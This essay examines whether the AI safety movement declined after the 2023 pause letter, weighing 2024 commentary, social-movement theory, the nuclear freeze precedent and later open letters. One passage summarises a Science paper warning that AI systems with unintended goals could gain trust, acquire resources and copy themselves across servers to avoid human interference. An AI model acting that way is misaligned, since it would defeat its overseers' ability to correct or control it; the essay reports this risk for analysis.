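# Has the AI safety movement declined since the 2023 pause letter?

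## The pause letter and the claim that the movement died

The AI safety movement is a loose group of researchers, funders, advocacy organisations, protesters and sympathetic company staff who want to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. In March 2023 one of its organisations, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter asking companies to stop training their most powerful AI systems for six months, but the companies continued. In May 2024 several journalists and columnists declared the movement dead or fading, and others said much the same at the end of that year.

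### Where the movement came from

The economist Tyler Cowen, a critic of the AI safety movement, outlined its history in a Bloomberg column that Financial Advisor reprinted. In his account, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, was among the first to set out the fear that AI might end badly for everyone. Bostrom treated it as one case of "existential risk", meaning a risk to humanity's survival or to its whole future. Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, later made AI safety a top priority. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable models, set up complicated boards with nonprofit elements to guard against building something dangerous. Cowen's outline shows that part of the movement worked inside the companies it worried about.

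The Future of Life Institute belongs to the movement's advocacy wing. Its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, told the US Senate that it had worked since 2014 on policy research, advocacy, grants and public education. He also cited the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, an early set of rules for governing AI whose drafting the institute coordinated.

People who work on AI ethics are mostly a separate group from the AI safety community, and relations between the two have often been bad. They study discrimination, misinformation and other harms that existing systems already cause. Häggström (2024) recalls in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discovered, when he joined OpenAI to work on safety, that the two communities "despise each other". Some of the May 2024 articles declaring the movement dead covered both groups, which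 makes it harder to tell which one they meant.

### What the letter asked for

The central request was narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The protocols were to be strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

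The signatories also wanted developers and policymakers to build, as a minimum:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- provenance and watermarking systems, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
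- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI will bring

None of these seven demands had a six-month limit, so judging the letter by the pause alone leaves out much of it. Three weeks later the institute published a paper for governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023). Its seven recommendations, which Stein-Perlman (2023) lists in *FLI report*, mostly match the letter's demands. But *Policymaking in the Pause* called on governments to regulate access to computing power, where the letter had spoken of tracking it, and left out the letter's call for institutions to deal with economic and political disruption.

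The letter called for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote it in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused charities. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power, with the pause applying above some threshold. They also admitted that the governance measures would take longer than six months, and hoped the pause would help build the political will for them. On that account, the six-month pause was partly meant to get governments to act.

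Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies. The early list was not entirely reliable, because somebody had shared the letter on social media before its release and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. The institute then tightened its checks. By September it claimed more than 30,000 signatures, and in August 2026 the counter stood at 31,810, so nearly everyone who signed did so in the first six months. Few people have a reason to sign a request for a six-month pause once the six months are over, and the count cannot fall, so it does not show whether support later grew or shrank.

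### Six months later

No lab paused. *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, which Axios published as the six months ran out, concluded that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term. Polls kept finding that voters were worried about AI, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, and regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish their rules. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, thought the White House commitments were "not nearly up to the task". He told Axios that the best hope of slowing AI down was now a summit the British government was planning for November. Axios called this a subtle reframing of his original goal.

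The Future of Life Institute's own review, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), claimed, among other things, that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The institute had organised the letter, so it was judging its own work. ChatGPT had come out only four months before the letter, and governments might well have held many of the same hearings without it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who signed the letter, complained in the same document that there had been much talk and many photo opportunities, but no new laws and no major company committed to openness about its training data.

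Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the authors had engaged in "virtue signaling" and had hurt their standing with the developers they needed to persuade. He may have been right, but by then the institute was addressing governments at least as much as developers. In September it recommended registering large stocks of computing power, auditing powerful systems, and licensing developers only after they had shown their systems to be safe. The institute was already changing its method eight months before anyone declared the movement dead.

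### The obituaries of May 2024

The writers who announced the decline were not all describing the same thing.

Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight*, of 16 May, is about power inside the AI industry. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had left the company that week. In late 2023 he had sided with the board members who fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, but then changed his mind. Axios considered him the last influential leader there to question Altman's push to release AI quickly. Altman's belief that society should use AI early and adapt to it had become the consensus in Silicon Valley. Musk, who had signed the pause letter, was spending billions on his own AI company. The public had got used to the limits of chatbots, so stories of extinction seemed more far-fetched. Axios counted AI ethicists among the losers too, but acknowledged that both groups still had "some footholds in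 Washington". The article is fair evidence about who was steering the companies, but it doesn't cover how many people worked on safety or how much money they had.

Chris Stokel-Walker's article in Fast Company Middle East, *The global AI safety movement is already dead*, is about the prospects of an agreement between states, which had never existed, and has little to do with researchers and campaigners. He wrote that a "united, global AI safety movement" had died before it got started. The article came out just before a second international summit opened in Seoul, with fewer guests than the first had drawn in Britain six months earlier. Canada and the Netherlands were staying away. Stokel-Walker reported that much of the meeting would take place by video link, as a small event ahead of a larger one in France, and he quoted an AI law researcher who blamed political tensions for AI regulation's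 drift towards regional rules.

Cowen's column appeared in the same days, and The Irish Times reprinted it on 23 May as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). He was criticising the movement in the ordinary sense, and wrote that May 2024 would be remembered as the month it died. He thought it had probably peaked in March 2023 with the pause letter, which he said "got nowhere".

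*The AI safety movement is waning* (Capelouto, 2024), a digest published on 21 May by the news site Semafor, combined Stokel-Walker's point about the thin guest list, Cowen's claim that the movement had died, and the break-up of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which had worked on keeping very powerful AI safe. Combining them blurred the difference between a treaty not coming and people supposedly giving up. Capelouto also made Cowen's evidence sound broader than it was, writing that "many" of AI's past sceptics had become more optimistic, when Cowen names two people and describes only one as an optimist. The news at the top of the same page was that sixteen AI companies had made new safety commitments in Seoul and that European ministers had approved a law on AI that day.

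The claim returned at the end of 2024 with a different explanation. TechCrunch's review of the year, summarised in OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024*, held that the technology industry had drowned out the warnings with a practical, prosperous vision of AI that also served its financial interests. Techdirt's *2024*, written from the opposite side, described an "AI panic" that captured the attention of Congress and the European Union in 2023 and then provoked a backlash. It presented the EU's AI Act and a Californian bill, SB-1047, as cautionary tales. Both accounts describe a movement defeated by its opponents. Neither requires its members to have lost interest, and a backlash would be hard to explain if nobody was campaigning.

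### Testing Cowen's evidence

Cowen gave the longest list of reasons. Some concern the movement's strength: who listened to it, what it could get done and what organisations it had. Others concern only whether its fears are correct. The two kinds need separating because a movement can grow or shrink whether or not it is right.

On 15 May 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and the three other members of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a roadmap for federal AI policy. Cowen took it as a sign that Washington would rather speed AI up than hold it back, and he was right about the emphasis. The roadmap urged spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation, and The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* found it light on specific regulation. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) gathered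 almost uniformly negative responses from civil society, and the directors of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the senators' nine closed-door forums in autumn 2023 a stalling tactic.

But most of those critics were speaking for civil rights, privacy and fair competition, and the safety movement's concerns fared better than theirs. The senators mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" on their first page of text. They asked for funding for the US AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to test advanced models. They also asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require testing before release, and to estimate the likelihood of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any task as well as people) and the size of its risks. By contrast, one law professor counted three uses of the word "bias" in thirty pages. The senators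 had also heard from both sides, and their appendix lists Cowen and Tegmark at the same forum on 24 October 2023.

None of this was binding. The senators "encourage" committees to "consider" and "explore" measures, and they propose neither a pause nor a new regulator. The roadmap indicates that the movement had access to senators but got little from it, not that the movement had died.

Cowen supplied a better counterexample himself. The biggest obstacles to AI development, he wrote, were the hundreds of AI bills pending in US states, including one in California that would, by his description, require approval in advance for advanced systems. He expected the federal government to sweep most of this aside with a milder national law. But a forecast that a movement's bills will fail is a different claim from a report that the movement has ended, and it is odd to find the main threat to an industry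 coming from the direction of a corpse. (Many of the state bills had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so they are not all to the movement's credit either.)

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released better models that spring. The releases are evidence that the movement could not slow the companies down, but that had been common knowledge since September 2023. They don't show how many people were still trying, because fast progress could as easily drive worried people into the movement as out of it.

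Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had closed, for what Cowen called "unknown reasons". This looks like the most direct evidence of decline on his list, because the movement lost a founding institution, but how much that weakened it depends on why the institute closed. In its farewell notice, the institute blamed its host faculty at Oxford, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and later declined to renew staff contracts. If that account is right, the institute closed because of a dispute with the university, not a shortage of donors or recruits.

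Cowen noted that share prices were at new highs, which he thought unlikely "if the end of the world were nigh". This is weak evidence, and only about whether the fears are right. Investors would still buy shares if they saw a small chance of disaster some decades away and a large chance of high profits before then. The argument has some force against anyone who says that doom is both near and probable, because investors who believed this ought to save and spend differently.

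Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, signed the pause letter and then published a paper with a model in which AI adds only modestly to world output. Cowen noted that the paper does not predict doom, but it is about growth, and Cowen himself thinks its estimate is too low. The paper also doesn't show that Acemoglu no longer supports a pause. Expecting small gains from AI is compatible with wanting to slow it down and, if anything, is a reason to do so. The letter's questions covered propaganda, the automation of fulfilling jobs and the power of unelected technology leaders as well as loss of control, and the institute said that not all signatories agreed with it on everything. Acemoglu's case suggests that the letter's coalition was always wider than the safety movement, so counting every signatory as a member overstates the peak from which the movement is supposed to have declined.

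Cowen wrote that Bostrom had moved to a more optimistic position in *Deep Utopia*, a book published that March. The book asks what people would live for if technology had solved their practical problems. An author can explore that outcome without thinking it likely. Even if Bostrom had completely changed his mind, he would be only one person, though his prominence would make the change embarrassing for the movement.

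Cowen wrote that top scientists were not publishing new models in *Science* or *Nature* that suggested AI would bring about the end of the world. Around the same time, on 20 May, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023). Its twenty-five authors included Andrew Yao, the first winner from China of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the late Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) described it as the first time such a large and international group of experts had agreed on priorities for governments.

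"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argues that companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals on their own. The reward signal used in training captures only part of what developers want, so a system may end up with goals that nobody chose. A capable system with such goals could win people's trust, acquire money and influence, and copy itself across servers to avoid interference. It might not even need to, because firms and armies under competitive pressure could hand over important decisions and cut back on human checking. In the worst case, the paper warns of an irreversible loss of human control and possibly "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". It calls for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also calls for rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set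 levels of capability, and for governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and halt their development. This revives the 2023 proposal for a pause, but ties it to what a system can do instead of a date.

This only partly refutes Cowen. He asked for models, and Bengio and colleagues offer none in his sense, since their article contains no equations, no probability of catastrophe and no estimate of when one might happen. They acknowledge that researchers lack a consensus on exactly how such risks arise. An economist may fairly answer that this is a policy statement by distinguished people and that the formal work is still missing. They had also circulated a version in October 2023, so its publication in the spring shows that they had kept their view over the winter but is not evidence of new alarm. Still, Cowen's sentence wrongly leaves the impression that eminent scientists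 had gone quiet. Stokel-Walker, oddly, cited the same article to support his own claim that the movement had died, because its authors complained that governments were doing too little. That complaint is evidence against the governments, but the fact that twenty-five people made it in that journal suggests the movement was still active.

Of Cowen's seven items, the roadmap, the products and the closed institute concern the movement's strength, and the other four mainly concern whether its claims are true. He has a partial defence. In *The death of the AI safety movement?*, on his blog Marginal Revolution, he narrowed the claim to "AI safetyism" as an intellectual movement, which does weaken if thinkers stop believing in it. But to show that this happened, he would need evidence that many believers were leaving, and he cited only Bostrom and Acemoglu.

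### The work that Cowen said was beginning

Cowen expected safety work to continue, writing on the blog that it would do so "under many guises, both private and governmental". In the column's second sentence, he says the real work of making AI safer began in the same month that the movement died, and by the end he says only that the movement's influence "may have waned". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #65*, a weekly newsletter sympathetic to the movement, thought the column's timing could hardly have been worse. He also reported that Cowen, when asked, retracted none of it.

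By safety work, however, Cowen meant that companies should build systems, release them to users and repair what went wrong, which is how societies had dealt with the printing press. The letter's signatories would not have accepted this as a substitute for their proposal, because they wanted confidence in a powerful system before anyone built it. The central disagreement is whether people will still be able to correct the first serious failure. They could do so after a dangerous book, but Bengio and colleagues think they might not be able to after a loss of control over autonomous AI, so they put the burden of proof on the developer in advance.

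A reader on the forum LessWrong, in *A fight between ‘Big Tech’ and ‘Silicon Valley’*, answered Cowen with a narrower claim, that the idea of getting safety through the self-restraint of AI companies had died. This claim fits the events at OpenAI described by Axios better than Cowen's does. It would also give the movement's members a reason to stop petitioning the labs and go to legislatures, as Aguirre had begun to do the previous autumn.

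## How to tell a fading movement from one that has changed form

As the obituaries of 2024 showed, "decline" can mean that a movement gets less public attention, that it has less money, fewer staff and fewer organisations, or that it has less influence on what governments and companies decide. These don't always go together, since a campaign can fill the newspapers for a month without an office or paid staff, and a few lawyers can get a clause into a statute that no newspaper mentions.

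In a review of research on the political consequences of movements, Amenta (2010) reports that scholars are revising the assumption that whatever helps a movement mobilise people also helps it influence policy. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, counts shifts in the federal budget, public support for a principle and media coverage among the possible outcomes of a movement, and warns against treating them as a single phenomenon. Anyone who claims that a movement has declined should therefore specify what fell, and since when.

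### Why attention falls

*Up and down with ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, gives the best-known account of why the public drops a cause, a pattern he called the "issue-attention cycle". At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is briefly confident that somebody can fix it. People learn what they would have to give up to fix it, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. They lose interest while the problem is still largely unsolved, and attention stays low for a long time, reviving only occasionally. Agencies and programmes created while interest was high often survive after it fades.

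If Downs is right, attention falls whatever campaigners do, so a drop in coverage of AI risk after 2023 would be normal. It would not show that any researchers had quit.

Downs was relying on his impression of one issue, the environment. Hogwood (1985) tested the idea across many areas of US policy, using changes in the federal government's own organisations as the measure of activity. The cycles were there, with different timings in different areas, and the busiest periods of organisation fell during the peak of public concern or just after it. If AI follows the same pattern, governments will be setting up new bodies as the headlines thin out, and an observer who follows only the headlines will report a decline in the very months when the cause is gaining ground inside government. (A new body may have no power, of course.)

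David Meyer, a sociologist at the University of California, Irvine, who has spent decades studying protest against nuclear weapons, makes a more basic objection in *How to Save the World*. He argues that explanations based on fatigue or inevitable cycles leave out how governments respond. In his view, people stop marching when officials appear able to manage the problem, because marching then seems less urgent. One way to choose between the two accounts is to check whether those in power responded before interest faded. Meyer would expect that they had, while Downs would expect interest to fade even if they hadn't.

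The environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote that reporters discover an issue, exaggerate it, look for doubters, and finally advise the believers on how to save their movement "or they pronounce it dead". She had seen this happen to environmentalism twice. As a campaigner, she had an obvious reason to blame the press, but her account is a useful warning against treating each column that declares a movement dead as independent evidence, since several in one month may reflect a single change in news coverage.

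### Stages, cycles and abeyance

Sociology textbooks commonly divide the life of a movement into emergence, coalescence, bureaucratisation and decline, a scheme developed from Herbert Blumer's mid-twentieth-century work. A movement can decline in several ways. The authorities may repress it, or its organisations may break up because of quarrels and bad management. Its leaders may accept jobs and favours from its opponents. It may also achieve its goals, or its ideas may become so widely accepted that nobody needs a movement to promote them.

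The textbook chapter *Social Movements* helps explain why winning can look like decline. It describes movements as doing "politics by other means" because they lack the access to government that interest groups have. A group that gains access has less reason to picket, so its pickets get smaller.

Critics of the scheme usually object that real movements skip stages, return to earlier ones, or occupy several at once, since one organisation may be hiring lobbyists while another is planning its first march. The scheme also counts victory as a form of decline, so showing that a movement has declined does not show that it failed.

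In the late 1970s, the activist Bill Moyer began to set out eight stages that successful nonviolent movements go through, as Democracy Uprising's *Surviving the Ups and Downs of Social Movements* recounts. In the fourth stage, the movement takes off. In the fifth, many of its members decide that it has failed, because its goals are unmet and the crowds have shrunk. In the sixth, it wins over a majority of the public. Moyer wanted to stop activists from giving up at the fifth stage, when they might be closer to success than they felt.

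Any defeat can be made to fit Moyer's plan, as when the pause letter is read as take-off and 2024 as the perception of failure. A movement that has failed for good also has unmet goals and tired members, and if success never comes, a believer in the plan can always answer that the movement is still in stage five. The plan can be tested only if its user says beforehand what the next stage would look like and by when, for instance majority support in polls for one named policy within three years.

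The political scientist Sidney Tarrow studied protest cycles, which are phases of heightened conflict across a whole society. Protest spreads quickly from one group to another, people invent new tactics and slogans, and loose crowds act alongside established organisations. A cycle begins when the authorities look vulnerable and ends in reform, repression or, occasionally, revolution. Even defeated movements leave something that later ones can build on. On this view, a movement may go quiet because the wider cycle has ended, even though its members care as much as before.

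Tarrow's explanation depends on "political opportunity", the openings that the political situation gives protesters. Meyer applied the concept to the peace movement in *Protest Cycles and Political Process*. He argues that small groups have protested against US nuclear policy ever since the bomb was developed, and that the political context explains why the wider public joins them only occasionally. But Meyer and William Gamson warned in 1996 that the concept might expand to cover everything that surrounds a movement. An analyst can nearly always find some opening or closing to explain an event afterwards. The AI safety movement is also an awkward fit, because it began largely among researchers and donors rather than in a wave of protest.

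In 1989 the sociologist Verta Taylor asked how a movement survives when nearly everyone has stopped listening. Her case was the National Woman's Party, an American feminist organisation, in the years between 1945 and the 1960s, when the press ridiculed feminism and feminists had few allies. The party kept a small, devoted membership and a goal, and the women's movement of the 1960s could draw on both. Taylor called such a period abeyance, in which a movement is quiet but keeps its organisations and core members and can mobilise again. Abeyance looks much like waning interest to an outsider, so telling them apart requires checking whether the core members have stayed.

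Abeyance is easiest to identify in hindsight. In 1955 nobody could have known whether the party was keeping feminism alive or dying slowly. A study of a movement that revived also doesn't show how many dwindling groups never did, so members of a defeated movement can console themselves with the idea of abeyance as easily as with Moyer's fifth stage.

A movement can also change because new members replace old ones. *Political Generations, Micro-Cohorts, and the Transformation of Social Movements* proposes that each cohort of activists keeps the identity it formed on joining, while newcomers form a different one in response to the circumstances they find. The movement then acquires new methods and a new tone even though no member has changed their mind. An outside observer would have to track individual members to distinguish this from a deliberate change of strategy.

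### What counts as influence

Most work on what movements achieve starts from William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which examined 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945. Gamson asked whether each group won acceptance, meaning that its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the interests it claimed to represent. He also asked whether the people it spoke for got the new advantages it had demanded. Combining the two answers gives four possible outcomes.

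| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **No acceptance** | Pre-emption | Collapse |

If a government made testing of AI models compulsory but refused to meet the people who had campaigned for it, that would be pre-emption. Inviting them to conferences while requiring nothing of the companies would be co-optation. Absorption, in which governments or companies adopt a movement's demands as part of their ordinary work, can happen with or without acceptance, so it covers both full response and pre-emption. The label "collapse" is less informative than it sounds, because Gamson's grid applies it both to groups whose members drifted away and to groups that fought to the end and lost.

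Gamson also found that bureaucratic groups succeeded more often, but that elites co-opted them more often too. Professional staff and good contacts could therefore be signs of either success or co-optation.

Critics objected that he measured success against each group's own goals. The sociologists Edwin Amenta and Michael Young proposed counting any collective benefit to a movement's supporters, because a movement can miss its goal and still bring them benefits it never asked for. The pause letter achieved nothing if judged by the pause alone, but it may have partly succeeded if its other demands count. By Amenta and Young's standard, any reduction in the risk of catastrophe would also count, but nobody knows how to measure that.

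It is also hard to establish who caused the benefit. Meyer points out that politicians seldom admit that protesters influenced them, so interviews and memoirs are poor evidence. He proposes looking for policy changes that are hard to explain without the movement. The pause letter came so soon after ChatGPT that its effect on policy would be hard to separate from ChatGPT's.

Meyer and Laschever (2014), in *Social Movements and the Institutionalization of Dissent in America*, describe five ways in which a movement enters ordinary politics. Its members take government posts, politicians adopt its ideas and often redefine them, legislatures pass laws, governments create agencies, and the movement's organisations become recognised lobbies. Members who accept gradual change join these institutions, while those who refuse to compromise end up on the margins, where they may keep campaigning or fade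 away. A movement can therefore thrive within government while its street protests shrink, and the two groups may have stopped talking to each other.

### The nuclear freeze, 1982 to 1987

Meyer (1993), in *Peace Protest and Policy*, calls it a riddle that US nuclear policy was fairly stable for four decades while protest against it rose and fell enormously. The most dramatic case is the campaign for a nuclear freeze. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, drafted its founding text in December 1979. The text called on the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

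Most of the figures here come from Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people (750,000 to a million, according to the International Disarmament Institute) rallied in New York, in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. The campaign's petitions carried more than 2.3 million signatures. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine, and more than 18 million people voted on it, 60 per cent of them in favour, according to Peace Policy, a University of Notre Dame publication. In December Congress held up money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the movement with this and thought that no modern president had previously lost such a vote.

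The nuclear freeze campaign then faded. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in spring 1983, but the Senate rejected one. Media coverage fell quickly after that year. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Ronald Reagan won the election in a landslide and never negotiated a freeze. Campaigners carried on until about early 1985, according to Common Dreams' *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign Prevented an Apocalypse, So Can the Climate Movement* (2015), but did not regain their 1982 numbers. In 1987 the campaign merged with an older organisation to form what became Peace Action.

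Public support for the freeze was steady when this decline began, so a loss of support does not explain it. In five polls taken during 1983, an average of 72 per cent of Americans supported the freeze and 20 per cent opposed it, almost the same as in six polls the year before. But the campaigners' methods had changed. *Disarmament Movements in the United States* describes large street demonstrations followed by intensive lobbying over the resolution and the weapons budget, where the administration won a series of close votes. Presumably some of the demonstrators had turned to lobbying and others had stopped campaigning.

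In *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993), Meyer argues that American government breaks movements up by dividing power among many bodies and giving challengers fairly easy access to some of them. He names three processes: marginalisation, depoliticisation and institutionalisation. In *How to Save the World* he adds Reagan's role. The administration had at first talked of weapons that would let the United States "prevail" in a nuclear war. Under pressure, Reagan called such a war unwinnable and took up arms control again, and a coalition that had united around a simple demand became harder to hold together. Policy changed well after the rhetoric did, and in the meantime military spending kept rising and NATO kept placing new missiles in Europe.

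The dates don't fit this explanation neatly. Reagan declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, and announced new arms talks in May. Both came before the rally, so the first concessions did not end the protests. Meyer could reasonably reply that he is describing an accumulation of responses, but that leaves room for other causes. The International Disarmament Institute points to organisational problems inside the campaign and to Reagan's re-election. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* calls the movement partly a victim of its own success and the reasons for its decline "possibly unknowable".

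By the early 1990s the American and Soviet governments had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons and were cutting their arsenals, and President George H. W. Bush had asked Forsberg for advice. Wittner gives the movement much of the credit, partly because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. Some of Reagan's biographers hold that he had always wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, in which case the protesters were pressing a president who already partly agreed with them. Meyer (2012), in *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?*, leaves readers to decide whether to call the outcome a victory for the movement.

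The nuclear freeze movement would have counted as co-optation on Gamson's grid at the end of 1984, because a major party had accepted it but no freeze had taken place. Eight years later, the outcome was close to full response. The crowds had faded by 1984, before most of the policy change came. The AI safety movement cannot count on a similar outcome, since it has never had millions of followers and the freeze movement eventually benefited from a Soviet leader who wanted a deal. The comparison does show that a movement's attention, capacity and influence can peak years apart.

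### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations could account for a quieter movement. Waning interest means people give the cause less attention, effort or money, with no matching rise elsewhere. In a shift in strategy, the same people pursue the same aim by other methods or in other places. Absorption and co-optation both bring the movement into governments and companies, but those institutions grant what it asked for only in absorption. The predictions in the table are inferences from these definitions and the research above.

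| Sign | Waning interest | Shift in strategy | Absorption | Co-optation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Fewer letters; past signatories do nothing else for the cause | Fewer letters, or letters with other requests to other addressees | Fewer letters, mostly about enforcing what governments have granted | Officials and companies sign broad statements that commit them to little |
| Money | Total giving falls as donors leave for other causes | The total holds up but moves, for example from research to lobbying | Governments and companies pay for work that donors once funded | Institutions pay for posts and events, but not for work that could delay a product |
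| Staff | People leave and nobody replaces them | The same people appear in new organisations or roles | People join governments and companies and have authority there | People join them without authority, and some resign in protest |
| Laws | Few new bills, and few defenders for existing rules | More bills, or bills in other legislatures, whether or not they pass | Binding duties that match earlier demands, with enforcement | Voluntary pledges, or laws without penalties |
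| Company conduct | Companies drop safety practices and meet little complaint | No clear prediction | Companies follow safety rules even when this costs them money or time | Companies publish safety rules and relax them once they become costly |
| Protest | Smaller and rarer | Larger or smaller, depending on the new method | Smaller, as moderates leave satisfied | Moderates leave, and those who remain turn on them |

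Several popular signs are nearly useless for choosing between the columns. Fewer letters and smaller crowds are compatible with all four explanations. Press coverage falls in Downs's cycle regardless of the cause. A researcher who leaves a charity for an AI company could belong in any column, but in the first only if the new job has nothing to do with safety. The number of companies with a published safety policy does not distinguish absorption from co-optation, because companies publish such policies in both cases.

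Laws are better evidence, but they aren't conclusive. After a large international movement against nuclear testing, governments agreed in 1963 to ban tests in the atmosphere. Meyer notes that the number of tests then rose, and argues that arms control helped protect the arms race from its critics. The treaty was binding and met part of the movement's demand, so it counts as absorption, but it also worked as co-optation. To tell which predominates, one has to look beyond a rule's text at what people do under it, preferably when obeying it means giving something up.

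A movement that shifts its focus to companies may still be pursuing political goals. *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* (2014) argues that protesters can change government policy by targeting the corporations that oppose a reform, because this weakens the opposition legislators face. Campaigning outside an AI company's office may therefore have the same purpose as lobbying for a bill.

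The most informative evidence is where the movement's people and money went. If signatories of a letter drop out of view, it matters whether they are now drafting bills or have taken up another cause. If a charity loses a grant, it matters whether the money went to a different safety group. This evidence is tedious to collect, which may be why commentators prefer to cite headlines.

The table has no column for defeat because defeat is compatible with every explanation listed. A movement can lose every vote and still keep all its members. Different explanations can also apply to different parts of one movement, or one can follow another, as when co-optation drives people to new methods or out of the cause altogether.

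### Level and share

Observers who agree on every number can still disagree about whether a movement is growing, because it can gain people while its share of the wider field shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of people working on AI safety grows from 100 to 300 while the number in AI research as a whole, safety included, grows from 10,000 to 60,000. The safety field has tripled, but its share of AI research has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

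The safety field's share of AI researchers falls whenever AI research as a whole grows faster than the field. Here the field tripled while AI research grew sixfold, so its share halved from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. To keep its original share, the field would have needed 600 people instead of 300.

Whether the field's size or its share matters depends on the claim. Size is the better test of whether interest is waning, and a field that has tripled is not losing interest, even if its share has fallen. Size also matters more for fixed tasks, such as drafting one bill. Share matters more when the work grows with the industry, for example if every new model needs testing, or when safety staff have to win arguments against colleagues who want to release a product. The same distinction applies to money and press coverage. Donations to AI safety can reach a record in a year when they are a smaller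 fraction than ever of what companies spend on AI.

Shares can also hide a decline. If AI research in the example shrank to 20,000 people and the safety field to 200, the safety share would return to 1 per cent even though a hundred safety researchers had left.

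## What the later open letters asked for, and who signed

People worried about AI kept writing open letters after March 2023. Letters are convenient evidence because each has a date, a demand and a list of names. The table covers six of the best known, and its last column lists events that followed each letter, whether or not the letter caused them.

| Date | Letter | Demand | Signatories | Count | What followed |
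|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | More than 350 (May 2023) | Hard to judge, as it named no action |
| June 2024 | "Right to Warn" | AI companies should let staff criticise them and warn outsiders | Current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 13 (June 2024) | OpenAI said it valued debate; a dispute over dismissals followed in 2026 |
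| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Ban the development of superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Scientists, politicians, celebrities and the general public | More than 15,000 (22 October 2025); 71,390 (July 2026) | No ban |
| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | The same ban, plus 32 other principles | Unions, religious bodies, and campaigners of left and right | More than 40 organisations (4 March 2026) | No ban |
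| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | US support for an international effort to make a slowdown possible | Employees of AI companies | 1,134 (28 July 2026); later 1,386 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; a voluntary White House accord came in September |
| October 2026 | Scientists' letter on containment | An international body to set containment standards and register incidents | Scientists from 34 countries | About 400 (13 October 2026) | The EU's technology chief had just called existing EU law sufficient |

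### What a signature measures

The organiser of an open letter usually collects some well-known signatures in private, publishes the letter with those names attached, and then lets other people sign online. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of people who signed the pause letter, reports that the Future of Life Institute had approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. People who sign later have often heard about the letter in the news, so the number of signatures partly reflects how much publicity it received.

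The reliability of signature totals also depends on the organiser's checks. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 signatures for the pause letter in under two months, far more than the Future of Life Institute claimed in September 2023. Their figure presumably included names that the institute had not verified. The counter on the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* stood at 71,390 in July 2026, but 5,000 of those signatures came from a parallel petition by Ekō, a campaign group. The organisations listed under *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the French Center for AI Safety twice and an entry that reads "Self". The American Federation of Teachers, a large union, counts as one organisation on the same list.

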